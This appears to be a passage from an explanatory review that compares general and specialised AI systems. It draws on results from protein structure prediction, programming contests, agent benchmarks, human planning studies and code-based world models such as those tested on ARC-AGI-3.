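Here dᵢ is the distance between the predicted and true positions of amino acid i once the two structures are laid over each other, and d₀ is a reference distance that increases with the length of the protein. For 150 amino acids, d₀ is about 4.6 ångströms (less than half a millionth of a millimetre), so an amino acid that far out of place counts half as much as one in exactly the right place. A perfect prediction scores 1.

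The chat models averaged between 0.147 and 0.224. A chain that goes in random directions scored about 0.14 on the same proteins. Specialist systems did far better on the full test sets.

| System | Input | Development set | CASP16 contest | Recently published structures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenDDE | Sequence and related sequences | 0.938 | 0.872 | 0.958 |
| OpenDDE | Sequence only | 0.438 | 0.368 | 0.370 |
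| ESMFold | Sequence only | 0.869 | 0.762 | 0.905 |
| SimpleFold-3B | Sequence only | 0.842 | 0.704 | 0.938 |
| Calpha | Sequence only | 0.808 | 0.635 | 0.900 |

OpenDDE, a recent system of the same kind as AlphaFold 3, loses more than half its score without the related sequences, so part of its lead over the chat models comes from information the chat models weren't given. But ESMFold does well without those sequences, so they can't explain the whole gap. The last column is the easiest test, since copying the most similar structure in the training data scores 0.844 there, compared with 0.469 on the CASP16 proteins.

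Calpha is an attempt to put protein folding inside a general model. The researchers took a chat model with 9 billion parameters, fed it the output of a specialist protein encoder, and connected it to a specialist network that generates coordinates. When a user asks for a structure, the chat model triggers this network, which receives information about the protein only through the chat model's activations. The researchers also built a version that sends the encoder's output straight to the coordinate network. For proteins of 100 to 299 amino acids, they could not detect a difference between the two versions. For those of 300 to 600, the version that goes through the chat model did worse on all three test sets, by 0.025 to 0.160. The two versions were trained differently, so the chat model may not account for the whole loss, but nothing in the results shows that its broad knowledge helped.

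After the protein training, the chat model's accuracy on 350 general exam questions fell from 77.4% to 70.3%, or about 25 more wrong answers. It fell even though a quarter of the training text was general material meant to preserve the model's other abilities. This is the negative transfer that Goldfeder and colleagues warn about.

AlphaFold's history is less helpful to the case for specialised systems. AlphaFold 2 predicted the structures of single proteins. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs, and DeepMind reported that it was more accurate than many tools built for just one combination of these molecules. The broader system did better because the same physics and chemistry govern all of them. AlphaFold is evidence that a model can leave out unrelated subjects, such as household chores, but not that every system should be as narrow as possible.

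### Language models for one profession

General models do much better on tasks that consist of reading and writing. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Bioinformatics* (2025), a review, finds that they often match or surpass earlier biology-specific models at reasoning, summarising and finding information. Specialised models are still clearly better at predicting protein structures, modelling gene expression and aligning sequences. The difference seems to depend on whether people have already put most of the relevant knowledge into words.

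GPT-4 outperformed specialist models in two well-known comparisons from 2023, one in finance and one in medicine. Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model, on text that was about half financial. GPT-4, released the same month, soon beat it on most of the financial tests that researchers gave to both, including questions that required calculations with figures from company reports. In medicine, Google's Med-PaLM 2 answered 86.5% of a set of questions modelled on the American medical licensing exam. Microsoft researchers then reached 90.2% with GPT-4 by designing prompts carefully, without giving the model any special medical training.

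Neither comparison was fair, because GPT-4 was probably far larger than Bloomberg's model, and Med-PaLM 2 was itself a general model that Google had adapted. Daniel Jeong and colleagues ran a better-controlled test in 2024, comparing medical models with the general models they were built from. The models in each pair were therefore close in size and date, and the researchers chose the best prompt for each model separately. The medical version was clearly better in only about one comparison in eight, and clearly worse in more than a third. All these models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. But the result suggests that when a general model has already been trained on a subject's textbooks, more training on that subject may add little.

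### Programming contests

OpenAI compared a specialist model with its general successor in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). The specialist, o1-ioi, was OpenAI's o1 model adapted for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. OpenAI trained o1 further with reinforcement learning on difficult programming problems, then added a hand-designed procedure for choosing which answers to submit.

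The procedure took advantage of the contest's rules, which divide each problem into several subtasks and let contestants submit up to 50 programs per problem. For each subtask, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs. It then wrote random test inputs, ran the programs on them, and grouped those that gave the same outputs, since they probably contain the same idea. A scoring formula, tuned on earlier contests, ranked the groups. The system then submitted the best candidates in rotation, starting with the hardest subtasks.

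In the live contest, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, placing it in the middle of the human field. Choosing 50 programs at random would have scored about 156. OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a general model trained with much more reinforcement learning and no procedure designed for the contest. For each problem, o3 wrote about a thousand programs, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had used the most computation. o3 scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360.

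Ratings from Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests, separate the effects of specialisation from those of a newer model.

| System | Codeforces rating | Share of competitors it outperforms |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89% |
| o1 with extra training on code | 1807 | 93% |
| The same, with the full selection procedure | 2214 | 98% |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8% |

Specialisation raised o1's rating by 541 points, mostly through the selection procedure. The next general model, o3, gained another 510 points without that procedure, partly because it had learned to do some of the same work itself. When an answer was hard to check, o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, and compared their outputs.

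This result is a good example of Sutton's bitter lesson, but it does not show that generality beats specialisation, all else being equal. OpenAI trained o3 later than the specialised system and with more computing power, and the version that attempted the IOI problems also had more recent training data. Those problems date from after its training cutoff, so it had not seen the answers in training.

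Later work suggests that specialised procedures still help newer models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025), Samadi, Ficek and colleagues reached gold-medal level at IOI 2025 by combining gpt-oss-120b, an openly available general model, with a procedure much like o1-ioi's. The procedure generates many programs, groups them by behaviour, ranks them and submits them in rotation. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026), a model from the Nemotron family scored 304 on the IOI 2025 problems without reinforcement learning on code, and 502 after five rounds of a method for correcting its own programs. The researchers then used what they had learned to build a model and procedure specifically for IOI 2026.

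A team preparing for next month's contest would therefore be sensible to specialise, while a company planning a product for the next five years should expect its specialised parts to become obsolete. Whether they do probably depends on the subject. Programming problems are easy to generate and a computer can mark the answers, so developers of general models can train on them at great scale. They can't do the same with a task whose data belong to one hospital.

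### One model with few tools or many

Researchers can compare language-model agents by keeping the model fixed and changing only what surrounds it. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) does this with a benchmark called General AgentBench, which has 496 long tasks taken from seven existing tests of web search, programming, reasoning over long documents, and the use of services such as airline booking systems.

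The domain-specific and general settings use the same model and tasks but give the agent different sets of tools. In the domain-specific setting, the agent receives only the tools for the type of task it faces, such as a command line for repairing software. In the general setting, it receives one long list of tools for every type of task, and has to work out the type from the request and choose its tools accordingly.

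| Model | Average score with domain-specific tools | With all tools | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.9 | 47.1 | −22.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.3 | 30.5 | −31.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.4 | 32.4 | −27.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40.9 | 37.0 | −9.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.4 | 45.0 | −7.0% |

Most of the ten models lost between 10% and 30% of their score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost the least, and its true loss may be smaller than reported, because its first average appears to weight the seven tests equally, while its second weights the four types of task equally. If both averages use the same weighting, its loss is under 1% whichever of the two is chosen.

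Such an average hides large changes in both directions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 16.2 to 23.1 on one web-search test but fell from 96.1 to 72.9 on a test of using many services. Li and colleagues found in the records that agents sometimes solved search tasks with tools meant for something else. In one case, an agent with only a search engine made six rounds of queries about a language model and learned little beyond its name. Given the full list of tools, the agent found the details directly with one that searches the catalogue of Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models.

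Because each model had the same parameters in both settings, the losses can't be due to missing knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 61.3 on long-document reasoning with the right tools and 24.0 with all of them. The experiment shows that an agent's score on a narrow benchmark can overstate how well it will do when users can ask it for anything, though it doesn't compare specialist and general models. The models date from 2025, and the wide differences between them suggest that developers can fix this weakness through training.

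### One harness for every environment

A harness can also contain instructions and programs that suit only one kind of task. *Exgentic*, by Elron Bandel and colleagues, tested agents without customising them for any benchmark, combining five agent designs with five language models on six benchmarks. According to Rodionov (2026) in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, among the commercial models, the choice of model explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of agent design, although the design still mattered for any given model. A common failure was stopping too early.

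Rodionov then studied a single harness, built on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, in three environments: the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, a set of mazes, and practical tasks on a computer's command line. The harness used the same code, prompts and tools in all three, and each environment supplied a description of its own rules. He first replaced an instruction to continue until finished with one to stop and report whenever the agent was unsure. Nobody read the reports, and a short program sent the agent a reminder of its goal and an instruction to carry on. This change improved the average score in the puzzle games with all four combinations of model and effort setting, and in seven of eight comparisons on the mazes. The command-line results changed only slightly, in both directions.

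Rodionov also had a specialised harness for the puzzle games alone. It organises the agent's records by level and attempt, makes the agent keep a written description of how the game works, and decides when to restart, but it contains no extra information about the games. Scores run from 0 to 100 and reward solving levels in few actions. Token use is given in millions, with an output token counting as one and input tokens, which are cheaper, as a sixth or a sixtieth.

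| Model and effort | General harness, with the new instruction | Cost | Specialised harness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 34.9 | 14.2 | 53.2 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 52.4 | 20.2 | 71.1 | 63.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 77.3 | 16.6 | 92.2 | 27.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 91.0 | 18.0 | 97.9 | 26.3 |

The specialised harness scored higher in every comparison. Its lead shrank from 18 points to 7 as the models improved, but high scores leave less room for a lead. With the weakest combination, it closed 28% of the gap between the other system's score and 100, and with the strongest it closed 76%. All the scores come from the 25 public games, so they are not comparable with official results on hidden games.

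As with o1-ioi, a newer model improved results more than a specialised design did. GPT-5.6 Sol in the general harness beat GPT-5.5 in the specialised harness, at less than a third of the cost.

To find the source of the remaining lead, Rodionov added one piece of the specialised harness to the general one, a short program that decides when to restart a game. The program restarts after a loss and otherwise avoids restarting. The agent's description of the games already included this rule, but the agent had not applied it reliably. This change alone closed between 34% and 60% of the gap. All the better-performing versions also used more tokens, so some of their advantage may come from extra computation rather than better organisation.

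### Training an agent in one domain

Specialising the model, unlike specialising the harness, can weaken it on other tasks, because training changes parameters those tasks rely on. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, in one text-based environment at a time, and tested it in the others. The environments were household chores (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop), laboratory experiments (SciWorld) and a puzzle about pushing a box to a target (Sokoban). The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

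| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them yet | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | **82.5** | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | **67.0** | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | **49.8** | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | **38.2** |

Each agent improved greatly in the environment it was trained in and became worse in all the others. The largest relative loss, and the most surprising, came from training on ALFWorld's household chores, which cut success on SciWorld's laboratory tasks from 18% to 10% even though the two environments involve much the same handling of objects. Training on Sokoban, which resembles neither, did less damage.

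Liu and colleagues propose that training does less harm when the environment gives the agent more information to read at each step and when its tasks require more planning, which they estimate from the number of steps an agent takes. ALFWorld's descriptions average 1,572 characters, while those of the other three environments average about 2,900 to 3,100. Sokoban and SciWorld, which are high on planning and at least fairly high on information, did the least harm overall. They kept this advantage after longer training in them brought the agents' gains closer to those in the other environments.

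Four environments are too few to establish such a pattern, particularly as the planning estimates for ALFWorld and SciWorld are so close, at 42.0 and 43.5 steps. The researchers call the evidence indicative. They made a stronger case by changing one property directly, adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to the descriptions in about half the training episodes. In relative terms, the agents' combined success in the environments they had not trained in rose by 7% after training in ALFWorld, 33% after WebShop and 6% after Sokoban. Having to pick out the relevant details seems to make an agent less likely to learn shortcuts that work in only one environment.

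The starting model had already seen demonstrations or practice runs from every environment except Sokoban. In repeats of some experiments without this preparation, training on WebShop cut success in ALFWorld from 25.8% to 10.8%, a much larger drop than in the table. Success in Sokoban, however, held steady without the preparation and fell from 14.1% to 9.0% with it. Broad preparation therefore protected the skills it covered but made others easier to lose.

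These agents were trained in one environment at a time, so the results don't rule out one model learning all four. Newt was trained on 200 tasks together to avoid this kind of forgetting. The experiment shows that a general agent can get worse at other tasks when it is turned into a specialist. A family might not notice this loss if a software update made its robot better at handling kettles but worse at doing laundry.

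A narrowly trained agent can also fail inside its own domain when details change. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to use tools for simple questions about places and calculations. They then renamed the tools, changed their rules, or made them return errors. Agents that learned by copying examples relied on the tools' familiar names instead of reading the descriptions of what the tools now did. Agents that learned from rewards understood the descriptions better, but were poor at recognising when a task had become impossible.

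### General agents that call specialists

A general agent can run a specialised program to predict protein structures instead of predicting them itself. This arrangement resembles Drexler's collection of services, with the general agent assigning tasks to them. It works only if the agent can find the right program, use it correctly, and recognise when it would do better without one.

In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) tested all three abilities. Their agents, built on three sizes of the Qwen3.5 language model, worked on a computer that held several published specialist models. An agent had to choose one, prepare the data and write the code to run it. The specialist was far better than the language model alone at three tasks: using a galaxy's image to estimate how far its light has shifted towards red, recognising stretches of DNA that switch genes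 on, and predicting which parts of an RNA molecule pair up. Over 8,640 runs, the researchers varied the information, time and instructions the agents received.

Their main measure is the share of the gap between the language model and the specialist that the agent closes:

G = (S − B) / (R − B)

Here S is the agent's score, B is the score of the language model alone, and R is the specialist's score in the researchers' own run. On the RNA task, B was 0, R was 0.735 and the agents averaged 0.628, so they closed about 85% of the gap between B and R. On the DNA task, they closed 84%.

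The 75% figure for galaxies is misleading because the language model alone started from such a low score. The measure is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. The language model alone scored −2.70 and the specialist scored 0.75. The agents averaged −0.11, which closed three quarters of the gap but was still no better than guessing the average. More than half of the completed runs failed to beat that guess by a clear margin.

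The fourth task tested whether agents can recognize when not to use a specialist model. It had 152 multiple-choice questions about astronomy, and AstroSage, an astronomy model with 8 billion parameters, was available on the computer. AstroSage answered 67.1% of the questions correctly, while the language model answered 96.7% correctly without help. The agents should have ignored AstroSage, but they used it in 99.8% of runs, and their average accuracy was 68.5%. They used it even when the task description did not mention it.

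Wiedmann and colleagues suggest that the agents assume a specialist must be better, or never think of testing their own answers. Giving the agents a computer full of specialist models may also have encouraged the mistake. There was only one task of this kind, so it is hard to tell how general the problem is. But when the researchers gave two of the models a tool that showed the score of any answer before submission, performance on this task still did not improve much. Those agents could have found out that they were doing badly, but they mostly failed to try the obvious alternative.

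On the other three tasks, agents did much better when the researchers told them which specialist to use and how to run it. These instructions mattered more than the size of the language model or the time available, and they also made the runs cheaper. Claude Sonnet 5, which the researchers tested separately, was more sensitive to time than to instructions. It made far fewer mistakes in using tools than the largest Qwen model, but it scored lower overall and cost more.

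Calling a specialist has another limitation, which motivated the Calpha project. An agent that runs a folding program can influence the prediction only through the inputs the program accepts. If a biologist explains that a protein changes shape when it binds a certain drug, the agent may understand this but have no way to give the program that information. Liu, Shi and their team want a general model whose reasoning can influence the predicted structure, but they have not yet shown that it can.

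### Knowledge, reliability and cost

The general systems sometimes failed because they lacked knowledge or skill. The chat models could not place the atoms of a protein, for example, and more time or better instructions would probably not have helped much. But in many other failures, the system already had the knowledge and skill it needed.

The clearest example is o1-ioi. When OpenAI lifted the limit of 50 submissions and let it submit all 10,000 programs per problem, its score rose from 213 to 362, just enough for a gold medal. It had already generated the better programs but had failed to select them. Li and colleagues found the same weakness in general agents on General AgentBench. Repeated attempts at a task raised the chance that at least one would succeed, but the agents often failed to pick the successful one. Working longer on a single attempt helped only up to a point, after which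 scores levelled off or fell, and agents sometimes failed tasks they had solved with less time.

Results also vary widely between runs of the same set-up. In the experiments with scientific specialists, such repeats accounted for about 54% of the variation in scores among serious attempts. A specialised harness can reduce this variation without teaching the model anything, as the program that handled restarts did in the puzzle games.

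Current agents still seem to have difficulty with a broad range of tasks. *OmniaBench* (2026), from Huawei Cloud and Peking University, has tasks from 354 areas of consumer, business and office software. On its harder subset of 644 tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 58.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 57.1. The agents had particular trouble with planning, keeping to a user's conditions and correcting their course. The test included no specialist agents, so it can't show whether a narrower agent would have done better.

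A specialist can cost less to use than a general system that is just as good. A hospital that sorts a million similar letters a year may prefer a small model trained for that purpose, because each letter costs less to process. A firm with a hundred different tasks that each come up twice a year would spend more on building specialists than it could save by using them.

There are few independent figures on what organisations use. *Measuring Agents in Production*, a 2025 survey with detailed case studies, found that about 70% of the deployed agents it examined relied on prompting an existing model without changing its parameters. Most also carried out at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. By this account, the typical deployed agent used a general model to do a narrow job, and its specialisation came from the instructions, the tools and the human supervision.

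## Building a small model when a problem calls for it

An agent could specialise itself by using broad knowledge to build a small model of the problem it faces, instead of relying on people to write its instructions and choose its tools. Psychologists have tested whether people work this way, and several groups have built programs that do.

### Maps with most of the obstacles missing

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, asked people to find their way through mazes on a screen. Participants moved a blue dot to a goal, past a black cross in the centre and seven blue obstacles whose positions changed with every maze. The researchers suspected that people plan with a simplified map that leaves out some of the obstacles. They defined the value of a map containing the set of obstacles c as

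VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

Here π_c is the best plan according to the simplified map, and U(π_c) is that plan's score in the real maze, where each step loses one point. The last term subtracts one point for each obstacle on the map. Including an obstacle that blocks the direct route is worth losing a point, because a plan that ignores it leaves the dot stuck, but including one in a corner that the dot would never enter only lowers the total.

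In the first experiment, 161 people each completed 12 mazes and rated how aware they had been of every obstacle. Ho and colleagues split the 84 obstacles into those the formula would probably keep and those it would probably drop, then split them again by whether people's average awareness was high or low. The two splits correlated at 0.52, so the formula predicted much of what people noticed but far from all of it.

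To test whether people were simply remembering the obstacles they passed, the researchers designed mazes in which some obstacles mattered to the plan but lay far from the best route, for example because they blocked a tempting shortcut. Another 78 people studied these mazes, moved through them with the obstacles hidden, and then said which of two obstacles had been there. The formula predicted both their accuracy and their confidence. It still helped to explain their answers after the researchers allowed for two control groups, one that looked at the same patterns without planning and one that followed a trail of crumbs along an earlier participant's route. In another version, participants uncovered obstacles one at a time with the mouse, and they tended to look longer at the ones worth keeping according to the formula.

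This is good evidence that people plan with small models even when they can see all the detail, but weaker evidence about what they store in memory. The maze was on the screen, so nobody needed to remember it in detail, and someone who knew a lot about mazes could still plan with a small model.

Ho and colleagues also leave open how people find a good simplification. Their program tried all 128 subsets of the seven obstacles and planned a route with each. That is far more work than planning once with the full map, so a person who did this would save no effort by simplifying.

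*"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that takes less computation, in which people simplify while they plan. A person imagines a sequence of events, looks where those events lead, and adds an object to the model only when it seems likely to affect what happens next. In a maze, the person would imagine heading straight for the goal, notice an obstacle in the way, add it, and imagine a new route. The paper's program makes useful predictions although it only ever includes a small share of the objects. The proposal would also explain why people remember an obstacle far from the route they finally take, since they may first have imagined going that way.

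### How well people understand a zip

In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published twelve studies of how well people think they understand the things around them. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener. Next, they wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question that tested their understanding of each, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

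People rated their understanding of an item lower after trying to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as capital cities, the plots of films, or procedures such as cooking pasta, so general overconfidence can't fully explain it. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) found the illusion for devices again in three studies with 607 participants.

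*Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports three studies in which explaining one thing lowered people's ratings of how well they understood quite different things. After trying to explain how a zip works, for example, people reported knowing less about how snow forms. The fall in ratings is usually attributed to people discovering gaps in their knowledge, but it may come partly from a general loss of confidence, so it is weaker evidence of missing knowledge than it first seemed. What people produce is more direct evidence. Many adults asked to draw a bicycle run the chain round both wheels, which would make it impossible to steer.

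*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people mistake knowing how to operate a device for knowing how its parts produce its behaviour, which may be one reason for the illusion. Most people understand a kettle only well enough to make tea with it, and they don't need to know more unless it breaks.

In *Folkscience* (2003), Keil connects these gaps with building models on demand. He argues that people hold skeletal frameworks of expectations, which limit the kinds of theory they consider when they need a richer one on the spot. They also rely on knowing whom to ask. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (2010), he describes ordinary people's explanations as coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent, and adds that scientists may not be so different.

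These findings are evidence against the idea that people carry one detailed model of everything. A person's model could still be general, because shallow knowledge of a great many domains is still general. The findings also do not show that machines have the same limits, since a language model can store far more about zips and kettles than any person could.

### A program about a tug-of-war

Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, turned the idea into a working system. Ideally, a reasoner would answer a question using everything it knows. That is usually impossible to compute and mostly wasteful, so they propose the approximation

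P(A | τ, K) ≈ P(A | M)

where A is the answer, τ the problem, K all the reasoner's knowledge, and M a small model built for this one problem.

In one example, Kay beats Avery in the first match of a tug-of-war contest but strains a shoulder muscle, which limits how hard Kay can pull from then on. Suppose someone asks who would win a rematch.

A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, first translates each sentence and question into a line of code. These lines refer to functions that do not exist yet, such as one that returns whether an athlete pulled a muscle in a given match. The model then writes eight versions of the relevant background in plain English, each with a list of which factors depend on which, and scores them to pick the best. In the published example, the background states that stronger athletes tend to try harder, and that pulled muscles are rare and affect only later matches.

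The language model then turns this description into a probabilistic program, a program that makes random choices. Each athlete gets a random strength, and a random level of effort for each match. An athlete has a 5% chance of pulling a muscle in any match, after which they pull with only 70% of their strength.

A standard procedure then runs the program many times, without the language model, and discards every run that contradicts the known facts. In one run, Kay might have a strength of 100 and Avery 75, with both at 80% effort. Kay wins the first match by 80 to 60. In the rematch, the injury reduces Kay's pull to 100 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 56, so Avery wins. In other runs, Kay is so much stronger than Avery that Kay wins despite the injury. The probability that Avery wins the rematch is the share of the remaining runs in which Avery wins it.

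This method is slow when the facts are unusual. Kay is injured in the first match in only one run in 20, and loses about half of those matches, so the computer needs about 40 runs for each one it keeps. The researchers kept 500 runs for each simulated participant, which would take about 20,000 runs in this example.

Three experiments compared the system with people, using short stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. Each story came with eight questions about things such as an athlete's strength, their effort in one match, and the result of a new match. In the first experiment, 78 people read full descriptions of how strength and effort decide the result. In the second, 80 people read vaguer descriptions and had to fill in the connections themselves. In the third, 20 people read stories to which other participants had added details, such as an energy drink that had just started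 to work.

In general, the system's average answers matched people's about as closely as one half of the participants matched the other half. They were usually closer to people's answers than the same language model's answers were when it worked alone, whether it answered directly or reasoned in words first. The system's advantage was largest in the third experiment, which included unexpected details, and absent for biathlon. The language model alone tended to give too much weight to surprises. When a fast athlete lost once to a slower one, it sometimes rated the slower one as better, despite all the other results.

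Because both sides of the comparison used the same language model, the difference can't come from what the model knew. It probably comes from the program, which makes every answer about a contest follow from the same set of assumptions. However, the third experiment used only nine stories, and the researchers chose the details added to them from 81 that participants had written. The measure was also similarity to people's answers, which may be wrong. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and Wong and colleagues expect newer reasoning models to be better both at answering directly and at writing programs, but they do not predict which improvement will be larger.

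### Programs that model a game

A program can also serve as an agent's world model. WorldCoder, which Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis introduced in 2024, has a language model write a Python program that explains what the agent has seen. WorldCoder keeps many drafts and chooses which to improve next partly at random, favouring those that explain the most and those it has revised least. It also favours programs in which the agent's goal is achievable. If the goal were to get hot water in a kitchen, it would favour a program in which some action produces hot water, and the agent would either succeed or learn something from the failure. WorldCoder needed much less experience than standard reinforcement learning in simple grid worlds, and it could adapt to a related world by editing its code.

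*Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, extends this approach to games with opponents, chance and hidden cards. The researchers gave the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro a game's rules in English and the records of five games. Gemini wrote functions that list the legal moves, work out the next position and detect the end of the game. The system checked these functions against every recorded move and sent any errors back to Gemini until the program passed every check or Gemini ran out of attempts.

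A planner called Monte Carlo tree search then used the program to choose moves. It tries out moves in the program, follows them to possible outcomes, and spends more simulations on the moves that have gone well. It ran 1,000 simulations before each move. The opponent was Gemini 2.5 Pro again, now choosing moves itself from the same rules and records.

The researchers tested the planner on ten games, four of which they invented so that Gemini could not have seen their code in training. In the five games without hidden information, the planner beat Gemini every time and did about as well as the same planner given the true rules. In the five with hidden information, it beat or matched Gemini in all except Hand of war, an invented card game.

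Games with hidden information require a second program to guess what the player can't see, such as the opponent's cards. For these games, the researchers measured how often each program was right on moves that had not been used to test it while Gemini was writing it.

| Game | Next position correct | Hidden information consistent with what the player saw | Calls to Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 99.8% | 100% | 4 |
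| Quadranto | 100% | 98.6% | 6 |
| Bargaining | 98.3% | 100% | 23 |
| Hand of war | 98.1% | 93.6% | 144 |
| Gin rummy | 74.6% | 53.8% | 500 |

The method failed on gin rummy, probably because the game's scoring has several stages that depend on each other. The planner still did better than Gemini, but mainly because Gemini played very badly and often forfeited by failing to give a legal move in time.

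In a harder test, the records left out the hidden cards, so the system could check only whether its guesses agreed with what one player had seen. For the bargaining game, the guessing program passed every check on the recorded games but was right only 67% of the time on new ones. The planner still beat or matched Gemini.

These results show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was better at writing down how a game works than at playing it. That model is now several generations old, so the size of the advantage is out of date. The approach also has a weakness that better models may not remove. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) repeats the result for noughts and crosses and Connect Four, but finds that predicting random games accurately does not guarantee that a program is good enough to play with. Rules that rarely apply are a central reason.

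Suppose a rule comes up in one random game in a hundred. Five random games have only about a 5% chance of including it, so a program that omits the rule will usually pass every check. But a good opponent may use that rule in every game. Planning can make this worse, because a planner looks for the moves that score best in the model, and some score well only because the model is wrong. Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap between test results and performance in use, in networks that almost always predicted a legal turn in Manhattan but got lost after a detour.

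Another successor, *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026), tries to transfer the skill of writing such programs to small language models, so that producing them takes less compute. A planner can use a finished program without any training, but it will play well only if the program's rules are correct.

### Learning a game without instructions

Lehrach and colleagues' agent starts with a rule book, but a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen may have none and have to work out what the appliances do by using them. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of turn-based games that test this ability. An agent sees the screen and can act, but nobody tells it the rules or even the objective. It has to explore, form a model that predicts what its actions will do, work out what counts as winning, and then win.

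The organisers released a preview with six games in 2025. According to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), each game had eight to ten levels, and each level introduced new mechanics, so an agent that had learned one level still had to revise its model on the next. An agent could take up to 96,000 steps per game in the final evaluation. The paper's entry recorded which actions led from one screen to another and systematically worked through the untried ones, without using a trained model of the games. It solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels, far more than agents based on the language models of the time.

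An agent with that many steps can therefore succeed through long search, without understanding much. The full benchmark guards against this by comparing the number of actions an agent takes with the number a person needs. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers' report written before the benchmark's release, treats this comparison as a measure of how efficiently the agent and the person learn. This efficiency is close to the speed of adaptation that Goldfeder and colleagues would measure.

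The score for a completed level is the human benchmark number of actions divided by the agent's number of actions, squared, up to a maximum. If the benchmark is 10 actions and the agent takes 100, it scores (10/100)² = 1%. An agent that completed every level but always took about 26% more actions than the benchmark would score around 63%, so the percentages are not shares of games solved.

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, people could solve every game, but the best score by a leading model was 0.50%. In July, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported a score of 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on its Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. The same day, the model scored 99.9% on the foundation's Provider Adapter harness, which uses features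 OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the material it has in view as it works.

The like-for-like score rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in about six months, so the March score was not proof that language models can't learn an unfamiliar environment. The foundation does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI. A small game is also much simpler than a kitchen, where an agent can't restart after a mistake.

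The model's parameters cannot explain the 37-point gap between the two harnesses. The second harness changes how the model manages a long record, so much of the remaining difficulty on the first was probably in keeping track of what the model had already worked out. Rodionov's specialised harness, which made its agent keep a written description of each game, also raised scores. Such a description is a small model built on demand, in English instead of code.

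A high score still doesn't show how much of a game an agent has modelled, because winning may require modelling only part of it. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025), by Archana Warrier and colleagues, addresses this by separating learning from testing. In its benchmark, AutumnBench, an agent explores a small grid world with no goal and no reward. It then has to fill in the missing part of a sequence of events, plan a way to reach a goal, or notice that a rule has changed. Since the agent doesn't know in advance which task it will face, it needs a model that suits more than one purpose.

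AutumnBench has 43 worlds and 129 tasks. The researchers tested 517 people recruited online and several reasoning models, including Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, and the people did better. More computation helped the models in some worlds but not others. People were also more inclined to restart a world, or to watch it without acting, which are useful ways to test a guess about its rules. These models are older than the ones that did well on ARC-AGI-3, so the results are a poor guide to how current systems would do. The benchmark's design is still a better test of a world model than a single score for winning.

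### Choosing what to include

The main objection to building models on demand is that someone or something has to choose what goes into them. To repair the kettle, the robot has to include the thermostat in its model and leave out the colour of the tiles. Philosophers call this the broad form of the frame problem. If only a system with knowledge of everything can tell what is relevant, then the small models depend on a general model rather than replacing it.

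The objection seems right about the need for broad knowledge. In the third experiment, a participant had written that an athlete's energy drink had just started to work, but nobody told Wong and colleagues' system how this would affect a tug-of-war. The language model, trained on a vast range of text, supplied the assumption that the athlete would pull harder. Hand-written models of the same sports could not handle this experiment at all, because their designers had not thought of energy drinks.

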